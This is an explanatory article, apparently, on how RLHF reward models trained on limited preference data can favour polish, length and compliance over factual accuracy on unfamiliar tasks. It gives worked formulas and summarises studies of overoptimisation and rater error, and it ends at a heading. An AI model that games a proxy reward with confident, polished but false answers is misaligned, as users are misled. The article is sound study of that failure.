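# Reward models on unfamiliar tasks: when tuning favours polish and completeness over factual accuracy

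## What is a reward model, and when does it fail to cover a task?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how highly a person would rate the answer. Chatbot developers adjust a language model until its answers earn higher scores, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can pick the better of two answers. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers that no person has looked at.

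The choices used to train a reward model cover particular prompts and answers, but the language model will receive other prompts and produce other answers. If none of the choices involved a certain task, the reward model still scores every answer to it, and tuning still pushes the language model towards higher scores. Those scores may track accuracy, but they may also track something easier to detect, such as a pleasant tone and the appearance of thoroughness.

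### From preference pairs to a tuned model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then have it produce two answers to the same prompt, ask a labeller which is better, and fit a reward model to many such judgements. Finally they tune the language model against the reward model by reinforcement learning.

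In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical pair of answers to a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones; the other vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere and physics. The labeller picks the first. A collection of prompts with answers labelled this way is called preference data.

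Such a label marks one answer as better than the other, but not necessarily as correct. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, both answers may be wrong and the pair may still be useful. The label also doesn't record why the chosen answer is better. The chosen answer about the sky is more accurate, more specific and better written than the rejected one, and the data doesn't separate these merits.

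To turn labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small, on average over all pairs:

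loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen answer scores three points above the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores three points below, so the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt would not change any predicted preference. More important here, the loss has no term for prompts and answers outside the data, so their scores depend on whatever regularities the network picked up from the pairs it had. Even within the data, many reward functions account equally well for the same preferences, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A feature that merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable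 from one that matters.

In the last phase the language model, now called the policy and written π, is tuned to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x and the policy's answers y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. The second term is the KL penalty, and its coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement.

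This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives in full. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). Substituting that and collecting terms turns the objective for each prompt into a constant minus β times another KL divergence, this time between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

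π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the starting model and multiply the probability of every answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

Under this formula, the odds of giving answer A rather than B equal the starting odds times exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β). A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A large β leaves the model nearly unchanged. Actual training only approximates the formula, since nobody can sum over all possible answers to compute Z(x). The formula has no separate term for accuracy, so tuning favours an accurate answer over an inaccurate one only to the extent that r scores it higher.

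### Other ways of scoring answers

Some developers do not train a separate scorer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models that output a score from "generative" ones, which write a judgement, and "implicit" ones, which are part of the policy itself.

Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, belongs to the implicit group. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z(x), and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. The resulting loss involves only the policy and the starting model, so developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The pairs are still the only source of information about which answers are good, so this method also fails to cover tasks that are missing from them.

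A language-model judge is a general model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers. It needs no preference pairs of its own. Its verdicts depend on its earlier training, the criteria in its instructions and the documents in its prompt, any of which can be inadequate. Developers can also use scores from any such source without further training. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

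### Overoptimisation

A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and tuning too far against it leads to a known problem called overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but higher reward no longer means better quality.

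Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against the small models, the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the true gain followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it followed d(a − b·log d). More preference data gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to direct methods, using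 GPT-4's judgements in place of true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best attainable gain from reward optimisation grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory makes the simplifying assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of every other's, so comparisons provide no information about an answer that was never compared, and the best guess for its quality is the average. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and in the experiment they did so on prompts held out from training, but much of the score for an unfamiliar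 answer is still extrapolation.

The KL penalty is the standard guard against these failures. Rafailov and colleagues justify it as a way to keep the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. The justification is weaker still for an unfamiliar task, because the penalty measures distance from the starting model, which may already give answers to prompts that the preference data never included. On those prompts, the reward can be misleading from the first step of tuning, well before what is usually called overoptimisation.

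Tuning with a reward model does not always reduce factual accuracy. When Lamparth and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with an ordinary reward, its factual accuracy did not change, and it fell only when they added a length penalty.

### Four kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is something the reward model needs in order to judge a task but that is missing from or rare in its training data. It can be a prompt, a kind of answer, a criterion or a piece of evidence.

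In the simplest case, a reward model fails to cover a task because its training data has no prompts about it. Suppose a developer collects preferences about recipes, holidays and cover letters, then uses the tuned model to answer questions about income tax. The data contains no comparison in which someone preferred an answer because it got a tax allowance right.

The training data can cover a task's prompts but lack some kinds of answer. Suppose the data include holiday questions, but all the answers came from an older model that wrote two plain sentences. The policy now in training writes page-long itineraries with opening hours and ticket prices, some of them invented. No labeller has compared an invented opening hour with a real one. This is one reason developers prefer on-policy answers, which are sampled from the model in training or a closely related model. Lambert notes that different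 models write in different patterns.

A missing criterion is harder to spot because both the topic and the style of answer may look familiar. For example, a shopper might ask whether a jacket is machine-washable when the product page doesn't mention washing. The right reply is that the page doesn't include this information. But if the page contained the answer in every training pair, labellers will always have preferred the reply that gave one, and the data will contain no example where declining to answer is right.

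A reward model cannot check an answer against evidence missing from its input. For example, a tenant may ask how much notice their lease requires. If the policy has the lease in its prompt but the reward model receives only the question and answer, "One month" will get the same score whether the required notice is one month or three. More training pairs cannot fix this, even if the labellers read every lease carefully, because their verdicts will appear random without the lease. The developer has to include the lease in the reward model's input.

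### Faults that look like coverage gaps

A reward model can also score replies badly on a task that its data cover, if the labels are wrong. For example, the data may include many pairs about income tax, but the labellers may have known little about tax and chosen the more confident reply. Zhong and colleagues note that uneven expertise among annotators makes labels noisy, and that this may matter most in knowledge-intensive tasks.

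It matters a lot whether such errors are random. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, and the growth with data followed the same trend, though a little less closely. Random errors of this sort fall mostly on close calls and tend to cancel out, but if labellers consistently prefer the confident wrong reply, more labels from the same people will only strengthen that preference in the reward model.

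A reward model may also be too weak to learn a distinction that the data contain. Gao and colleagues had to discard two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they did barely better than chance, while larger ones learned in the same setup. When the experiments used fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the problem was a shortage of data, and reward models of every size stayed near chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference, whereas one pass over four times as many did substantially better. All these faults appear as a high score for a bad answer, but they need different repairs (new pairs, better labels or a larger model), and developers can test which fault they have.

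### Precision, completeness and polish

"Accurate" and "good" are too imprecise to describe the effects of a gap in a reward model's coverage. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true or, when the answer must rely on supplied documents, supported by those documents. Completeness is how much of the relevant information the answer includes. Polish covers tone, fluency, formatting and apparent thoroughness, regardless of whether the content is true. Suppose someone asks which two people first climbed Mount Everest, in what year and by which route. The correct answer is Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, in 1953, by the southeast ridge.

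| Answer | Precision | Completeness | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay." | 2 of 2 claims true | 2 of 4 facts | Low |
| "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, 1953, southeast ridge, American expedition, led by George Mallory." | 4 of 6 claims true | 4 of 4 facts | Low |
| "Great question! In 1952, after a daring climb up the north ridge, **Edmund Hillary** stood on the roof of the world." | 1 of 3 claims true | 1 of 4 facts | High |

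Completeness and polish both matter. An answer about drug interactions that mentions only one of three dangers can do harm even if everything in it is true, and a correct explanation is no help if nobody can follow it. Avoiding false claims is not enough either, since a model can do that by declining every question. It is therefore reasonable for a reward model to give credit for thoroughness and good prose. The dispute is over how much credit to give them relative to accuracy. Preference labels settle this only indirectly, because each label combines all three qualities into a single choice. A reward model can learn to give accuracy enough weight if its data contain many pairs in which a plain, accurate answer is preferred to a polished, false one. Without any such pairs, the weight it gives to accuracy is unpredictable.

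## Why would a reward model fall back on polish when it does not know the task?

When a task is missing from the preference data, it is easier to predict how a reward model will weigh polish than how it will weigh accuracy, because polish looks much the same whatever the subject. An answer about pancakes and one about income tax can both have headings, smooth sentences, a courteous opening and a generous number of points. But checking the pancake recipe requires knowing the right amount of flour, which doesn't help anyone check a tax allowance. Preference data about recipes, holidays and cover letters can therefore teach a reward model a good deal about polish and very little about tax.

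### What preference pairs can teach

A toy reward model with only three features is enough to see how this happens. Let p stand for an answer's polish, a_R for its accuracy about recipes and a_T for its accuracy about tax, and let the score be

r = w_p · p + w_R · a_R + w_T · a_T.

The weights start near zero. For each pair in the data, training on the Bradley-Terry loss changes each weight by

η · g · (feature in the chosen answer − feature in the rejected answer),

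where η is a small step size and g = σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong order. Neither of two recipes has anything to do with tax, so the difference in a_T is zero and w_T does not move. Another million recipe pairs would leave it where it was. The weight on polish changes with every pair whose answers differ in polish, on any subject, and it tends to rise if labellers choose the more polished answer more often than not. When a tax question finally arrives, polish is the only feature with a sizeable weight on which the candidate answers differ.

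Labellers may like polish in its own right, but a reward model can learn to favour it even if they don't. In many preference datasets the better answer is probably also the tidier one, so a model that cannot reliably measure accuracy can lower its loss by relying on tidiness instead. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in agents that learn behaviour from preferences. They found that noisy preferences and distractor features, which do not cause the preference, made the learned reward worse. Optimising such a reward led the agent away from the situations in the training data and towards behaviour with a high predicted reward but a low true reward.

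The factor g adds to the problem. Once polish gives the chosen answer a three-point lead, g is about 0.05, a tenth of its value at a tie, and the model learns little more from the pair about accuracy or anything else. But when a plain answer beat a polished one, g is close to 1, and training keeps making large updates until the model either learns what made the plain answer better or memorises the pair.

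Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the same rule for reward models built on language models. Such a network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and an ordinary reward model's score is a weighted sum of that list. One training step on a pair changes the score of any other answer by approximately

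η · g · ⟨h(other answer), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The score of a tax answer therefore moves only to the extent that its representation overlaps with the differences between chosen and rejected answers about other things. The derivation keeps h fixed and trains only the weights on top of it. Developers usually train the whole network, which adds terms that are harder to interpret.

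The toy model treats accuracy about recipes and accuracy about tax as unrelated, and the argument could fail if they are related. The underlying language model was trained on text about both subjects, and its representations may include a feature common to all correct statements. Training on recipe pairs would then increase the weight on that feature, which would raise the scores of accurate tax answers. Experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

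### Tuning on a reward for polish alone

Suppose the transfer fails completely, so that every polished answer to a tax question gets a reward of 1 and every plain answer gets 0, whether or not the answer is correct. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each polished answer by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the probability of each plain answer unchanged. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

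In this example, the starting model gives an accurate, plain answer 40% of the time, an accurate, polished one 20%, a wrong, plain one 10% and a wrong, polished one 30%. Multiplying each share by its factor gives 0.40, 1.48, 0.10 and 2.22. Dividing these by their total, about 4.2, gives the middle column of the table. The last column repeats the calculation with a second point for accuracy, so an accurate, polished answer gets a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Percentages are rounded.

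| Answer | Starting model | After tuning for polish | After tuning for polish and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, plain | 40% | 10% | 18% |
| Accurate, polished | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| Wrong, plain | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong, polished | 30% | 53% | 14% |
| **All accurate answers** | 60% | 45% | 86% |
| **All polished answers** | 50% | 88% | 81% |

The polish-only reward does not penalise accuracy, and accurate, polished answers even become more common. Overall accuracy still falls from 60% to 45% because the model's plain answers had mostly been accurate. Polish itself does no harm. When accuracy also earns a point, as in the last column, accuracy rises to 86% and polish still climbs to 81%. In this example, an accuracy weight of about 0.31, less than a third of the weight on polish, would be enough to keep accuracy at 60%.

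These numbers are for an ideal optimiser. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) compared trained policies with the same formula on a task whose reward they knew exactly. After two million training samples, the policies still earned clearly less reward than the formula allowed, though longer training closed most of the gap. A real policy would therefore shift in the direction the table shows, but might not shift as far.

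The loss of accuracy depends on the starting probabilities. A reward that ignores accuracy multiplies right and wrong polished answers by the same factor, so 40% of the polished answers are accurate both before and after tuning. For plain answers the figure stays at 80%. Tuning changes only how often the model gives each kind. If q is the share of polished answers before tuning and q′ the share afterwards, then

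change in accuracy = (q′ − q) · (accuracy of polished answers − accuracy of plain answers).

Here the change in accuracy is (0.88 − 0.50) · (0.40 − 0.80), a fall of 15 percentage points. When q′ is larger than q, accuracy can fall only if the starting model's polished answers were less accurate than its plain ones. If the two kinds are equally accurate, tuning doesn't change accuracy, however strong it is. If the polished answers are right 80% of the time and the plain ones 40%, the same reward raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. When the reward has many levels instead of two, whether accuracy first rises or falls depends on the covariance between reward and accuracy among the starting model's answers.

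The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt, because the formula shifts probability only among those answers. Suppose a model writes longer answers to harder questions, but length makes no difference to accuracy on any single question. Its longer answers will be less accurate overall, yet tuning for length would not change its accuracy.

### Why longer answers often meet the condition

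Length is the sign of thoroughness most likely to come with lower accuracy on the same question. A model asked for ten facts about a minor politician can pick the ten it has the best grounds for. If asked for twenty, it must add ten more doubtful ones. Suppose the first ten claims are each 90% likely to be true and the next ten 60%. On average, the long answer is more complete, with 15 true claims instead of 9, but it also has 5 false claims instead of 1, which lowers its factual precision from 90% to 75%. A reward for apparent thoroughness favours the long answer, as would some readers, but readers who need to rely on every line would prefer the short one.

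Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, split each text into single claims, and had a language model check every claim against Wikipedia and, where that failed, against Google results. This procedure agreed with human checkers on 89% of 786 sampled claims. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Only the requested length varied, so this is the same-prompt comparison the condition requires.

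Zhao and colleagues then tried to find out why. They tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones by planting an error in the first sentence of a biography, but the precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% without the error). They also tested whether models lose accuracy after a long stretch of text. They had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life before one on the person's career, and lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the second by only a quarter of a percentage point. The amount the model had to write about one topic did matter. Texts split between two topics, such as early life and career, were 2 to 3 percentage points more precise than texts of the same length on either topic alone. They conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts.

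The real effect is much smaller than the one in the invented example. The 400 extra words in these biographies were still about 89.5% accurate, assuming that claims come at a steady rate per word and that a long biography starts with the same material as a short one. The results come from a single model, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations. A reward for length alone would probably lower precision in biographies of this kind by only a few points.

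Friendly openings and bold headings add no claims, so the argument about running out of facts doesn't apply to them. Rewarding them reduces accuracy only if the starting model's friendlier or better-formatted answers are more often wrong for some other reason.

### Do learned preferences for length carry over to new pairs?

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, offer the most direct evidence of how much weight reward models give to surface features. They used two collections of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 models. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 people, with all answers from one model. For each collection, they trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on 25 overlapping subsets, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and left out for the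 other five. This let them compare how well reward models ranked a pair when they had trained on it and when they had not.

To find out what drove the difference, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, including length, vocabulary, emotion, politeness and whether it did what the user asked. They trained a small network to predict the reward models' success from the differences in these features between the chosen and the rejected answer. They then used Shapley values, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to see which features influenced the network's predictions.

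Length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on unseen PRISM pairs as on pairs from the reward models' training data, and twice as much in Community Alignment. On unseen pairs, the reward models did well when people had preferred the longer answer and badly when they had preferred the shorter one. They ranked pairs with a preferred shorter answer correctly mainly after training on that exact pair. The PRISM pairs that most needed memorising were often ones where the user had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. This is what one would expect from the factor g, with the models learning a general rule that longer is better and memorising the exceptions one by one.

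Similarly, the reward models readily favoured answers that did as the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. In a task such as the jacket question, where the right reply is that the product page doesn't mention washing, this habit would favour the wrong answer. The evidence comes mainly from PRISM, because the two answers in Community Alignment seldom differed in whether they refused.

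Politeness and sycophancy (going along with the user's view) mattered much less, ranking among the weaker groups of features in both collections. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which model had written the answer, a stylistic feature specific to that collection. In these experiments, then, the reward models fell back on length, compliance and the style of particular models, which is a narrower set of features than "polish" suggests.

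The experiment shows that reward models rely more heavily on a crude rule about length when they score unfamiliar pairs. It doesn't show what they do on a task missing from their training data, because the unfamiliar pairs came from other users of the same collection. None of the 84 features records whether an answer is true, and the influences are only statistical associations, because Verhoeven and colleagues didn't change the answers to test for effects. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters and got much the same results.

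### Does a sense of accuracy carry over too?

Tasks missing from the training data would be less of a problem if reward models learned a general feature for correctness. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on one domain and tested them on others, using six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. From each language model they trained an ordinary reward model, which they call explicit, and an implicit one of the kind used in direct preference optimisation. They measured how often a reward model gave the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

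| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Chat answers reworded or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
| Maths | New maths pairs | 97% | 97% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 99% | 52% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The explicit reward models trained on maths were nearly perfect on both sets of maths pairs. The implicit ones matched them on new pairs from the same collection but fell to about chance on the other benchmark. Both kinds scored about chance on chat and code, so what the explicit models had learned about correct solutions did not help there, as the mechanism predicts. The chat-trained models scored 62% on maths and 72% on code, so something useful did carry over, although a general chat collection may well contain some maths and code.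 "Near zero" is therefore a fair description of the weight on accuracy after narrow training, but too low after broad training.

The maths result also bears on the idea that reward models always fall back on polish. If the maths-trained models had done so, and the chat labels favoured polished answers, the models should have beaten chance on chat pairs, but they did not. A plausible reason is that the preferred answer in a maths pair is the one with the correct solution, so the models learned to give presentation little weight. A reward model falls back on whatever its training data rewarded, which will be polish when the data is ordinary chat.

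Razin and colleagues mainly studied a different surface cue, the exact wording of an answer. In one experiment they wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases with the same meaning, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. According to their analysis, a training step that raises an implicit reward model's score for one wording can lower its score for another that would have fitted in the same place, because the two compete for probability.

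This is strong evidence that a reward model can fit its data through superficial features and fail once those features change. But a preference for particular words is different from a preference for polish, and doesn't predict that a model will favour long or well-formatted answers. The chat-trained implicit models relied more on wording than the explicit ones but did better on maths and code, so reliance on surface cues within a task does not by itself determine how a reward model will do on a new one.

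A third line of work tries to remove the shortcuts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, divide the influences on an answer into the prompt's intention and everything unrelated to it, such as length or an agreeable tone. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. An answer that addresses the prompt should make this easy, and padding shouldn't help. Adding the reconstruction error to the training of a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%.

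That improvement fits the mechanism, since it came from strengthening the part of the signal that depends on the prompt. But it wasn't tested on an unfamiliar task, and the method rewards relevance more than truth, so an answer that gives the wrong tax allowance can still do well because it is clearly about tax. The decoder picked an original answer over a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling the answers people had chosen from those they had rejected. The method also assumes that the signal can be split into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't, yet the right length for an answer often depends on the question.

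### An early case: style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues found a contrast of this kind in 2019, when they tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human choices. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, and labellers picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In two other tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. For each task, they compared offline data, in which all the labelled answers came from the starting model, with online data, for which they kept collecting labels on new answers as the model changed.

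For style, 5,000 offline comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the starting model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description, and online data brought no clear benefit. Online data did help with summaries, even when there were 60,000 labels. Labellers preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline model's in 71% of cases according to the paper's text, or 64% according to its results table. Ziegler and colleagues also say that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

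The contrast is consistent with the idea that a reward model learns style from a little data of almost any kind but needs much more specific data to learn accuracy, though it does not establish this. The remark about inaccuracy is based on reading samples, and the paper's count of accurate summaries excludes the offline model. The offline data also contained plenty of summaries, so the task was not missing, but none came from the tuned policy. A reward model may overrate unfamiliar answers whether or not they are polished.

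The online models show that rewarding a surface feature can improve accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each source, they judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 for the starting model on each. The tuned models improved largely by copying whole sentences, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying, like length, is a surface feature that labellers can spot quickly, but copied sentences are usually true, so rewarding copying made the summaries more accurate. Labellers also preferred the Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, which Ziegler and colleagues took as a sign that the labels did not measure the quality they had wanted.

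## How strongly do human labels and reward models favour polish over accuracy?

A reward model could favour polish because the people who labelled its data did, or because it weights polish more heavily than people do. If the labellers favoured polish, their labels would be a poor guide to accuracy even on tasks that the data cover well. Researchers have looked for both problems, first by checking what human raters notice and then by giving people and reward models the same pairs of responses to compare.

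### What people notice when they rate answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much each of ten faults lowers people's ratings of a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most from four language models with 6 to 52 billion parameters and the rest from existing reference texts. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of the faults, if any, each text had. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the rating points lost to each fault.

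| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| False statement | 0.35 |
| Misreporting the text in the prompt | 0.21 |

The other four faults, which include bad grammar and self-contradiction, were the rarest and had no measurable effect. A false statement lowered an answer's score by about a third of a point, less than half the drop for using the wrong format. Misreporting the source article lowered a summary's score by even less.

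People may care more about truth than these small penalties suggest. The raters never saw the second group's marks, so a false statement they overlooked could not affect their ratings. The second group also agreed less about false statements than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and random mistakes in the marks pull the estimated penalty towards zero. The 0.35 penalty therefore depends on both how much people mind a false statement and how often anyone notices one, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn this combined effect.

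A second experiment tested how well people notice errors. Hosking and colleagues had five language models write 1,500 more answers. Some answers were written under a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the faults, and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

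| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in answers written with no instruction about tone. They reported more than half as many when the answers sounded cautious and less than a tenth as many when the answers sounded assertive. The two groups ranked the three tones in opposite orders of accuracy, with the assertive answers looking the most accurate to the crowdworkers even though the researchers found the most errors in them.

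The reversed order is less certain than the number of missed errors. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the experiment's five instructions, each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. But neither the small samples nor the possible bias could easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

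The crowdworkers had little time to look anything up. They earned 60 pence for checking each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Better-paid or better-trained labellers would probably catch more errors, and Hosking and colleagues recommend using them. The figures are better evidence of what quick, cheap labelling misses than of what careful experts would miss.

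Asking people to rate accuracy on its own may not solve the problem, because their general impression of an answer can affect the rating. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its statements are no less true. The crowdworkers still marked it as less factual, apparently because they already thought it was bad. Going through the list of faults first did direct people's attention to some extent, as their overall ratings then followed the faults more closely than the ratings of people who had not seen the list.

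Ratings of overall quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68) and of complex language (0.53). Such correlations could arise because good answers strike people as assertive. The hidden instructions provide better evidence. The instruction to sound assertive raised the average rating slightly, and the instruction to sound cautious produced the lowest ratings of all. Some of that penalty was deserved, since the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

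By contrast, the researchers found errors in fewer of the answers written in technical language (18.6%) than of those in simple words (25.0%). These samples are small too, but if the difference is real, a preference for technical language would have made the chosen answers more accurate.

### Do reward models exaggerate what people like?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and reward models judged the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair were meant to differ in only one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness (touching on many points without saying anything specific about them).

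When a language model rewrites an answer to make it longer, it may also change the wording in ways that raise its reward model score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature being tested and then to remove it. They compared only the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should be present in both.

Three people judged each of the 100 pairs made for each feature, and the majority verdict was used. The four reward models were open, had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

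The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. But they chose the version with more structure, such as lists, about as often as people did, in 89.5% of pairs. They chose the version that agreed with the user slightly less often than people, who chose it about 50% of the time. General language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose that version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

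Reward models therefore exaggerated the appeal of some kinds of polish and not others. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and on over 50% of pairs for jargon. If people and reward models had chosen independently, at their observed rates of 20.9% and 47.5%, they would have disagreed on about 49% of jargon pairs. The reward models' choices on jargon were therefore essentially no help in predicting which version people would choose.

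Some of the disagreement with the human majority arises because the people disagreed with one another. On length, their agreement averaged 71.9%, on a measure that cannot fall below 66.7% when there is a majority, which implies that about five in six verdicts were two-to-one votes. Another three people might have decided many of these pairs differently, so even a perfect reward model would have disagreed with the majority fairly often. But random voting can't explain the difference between 33.7% and 60.1%, because it would have pushed the human figure towards 50%.

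These percentages measure how often the answer with a given feature wins when little else differs, not how much reward the feature adds. A reward model that gave lists a bonus of a hundredth of a point would choose the list every time if the answers were otherwise equal. The effect on tuning depends on the size of the bonus and what it can outweigh. The pairs also contain no deliberate errors, so they can't show whether a reward model would score a false answer with a list above an accurate one without a list.

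### Where the excess comes from

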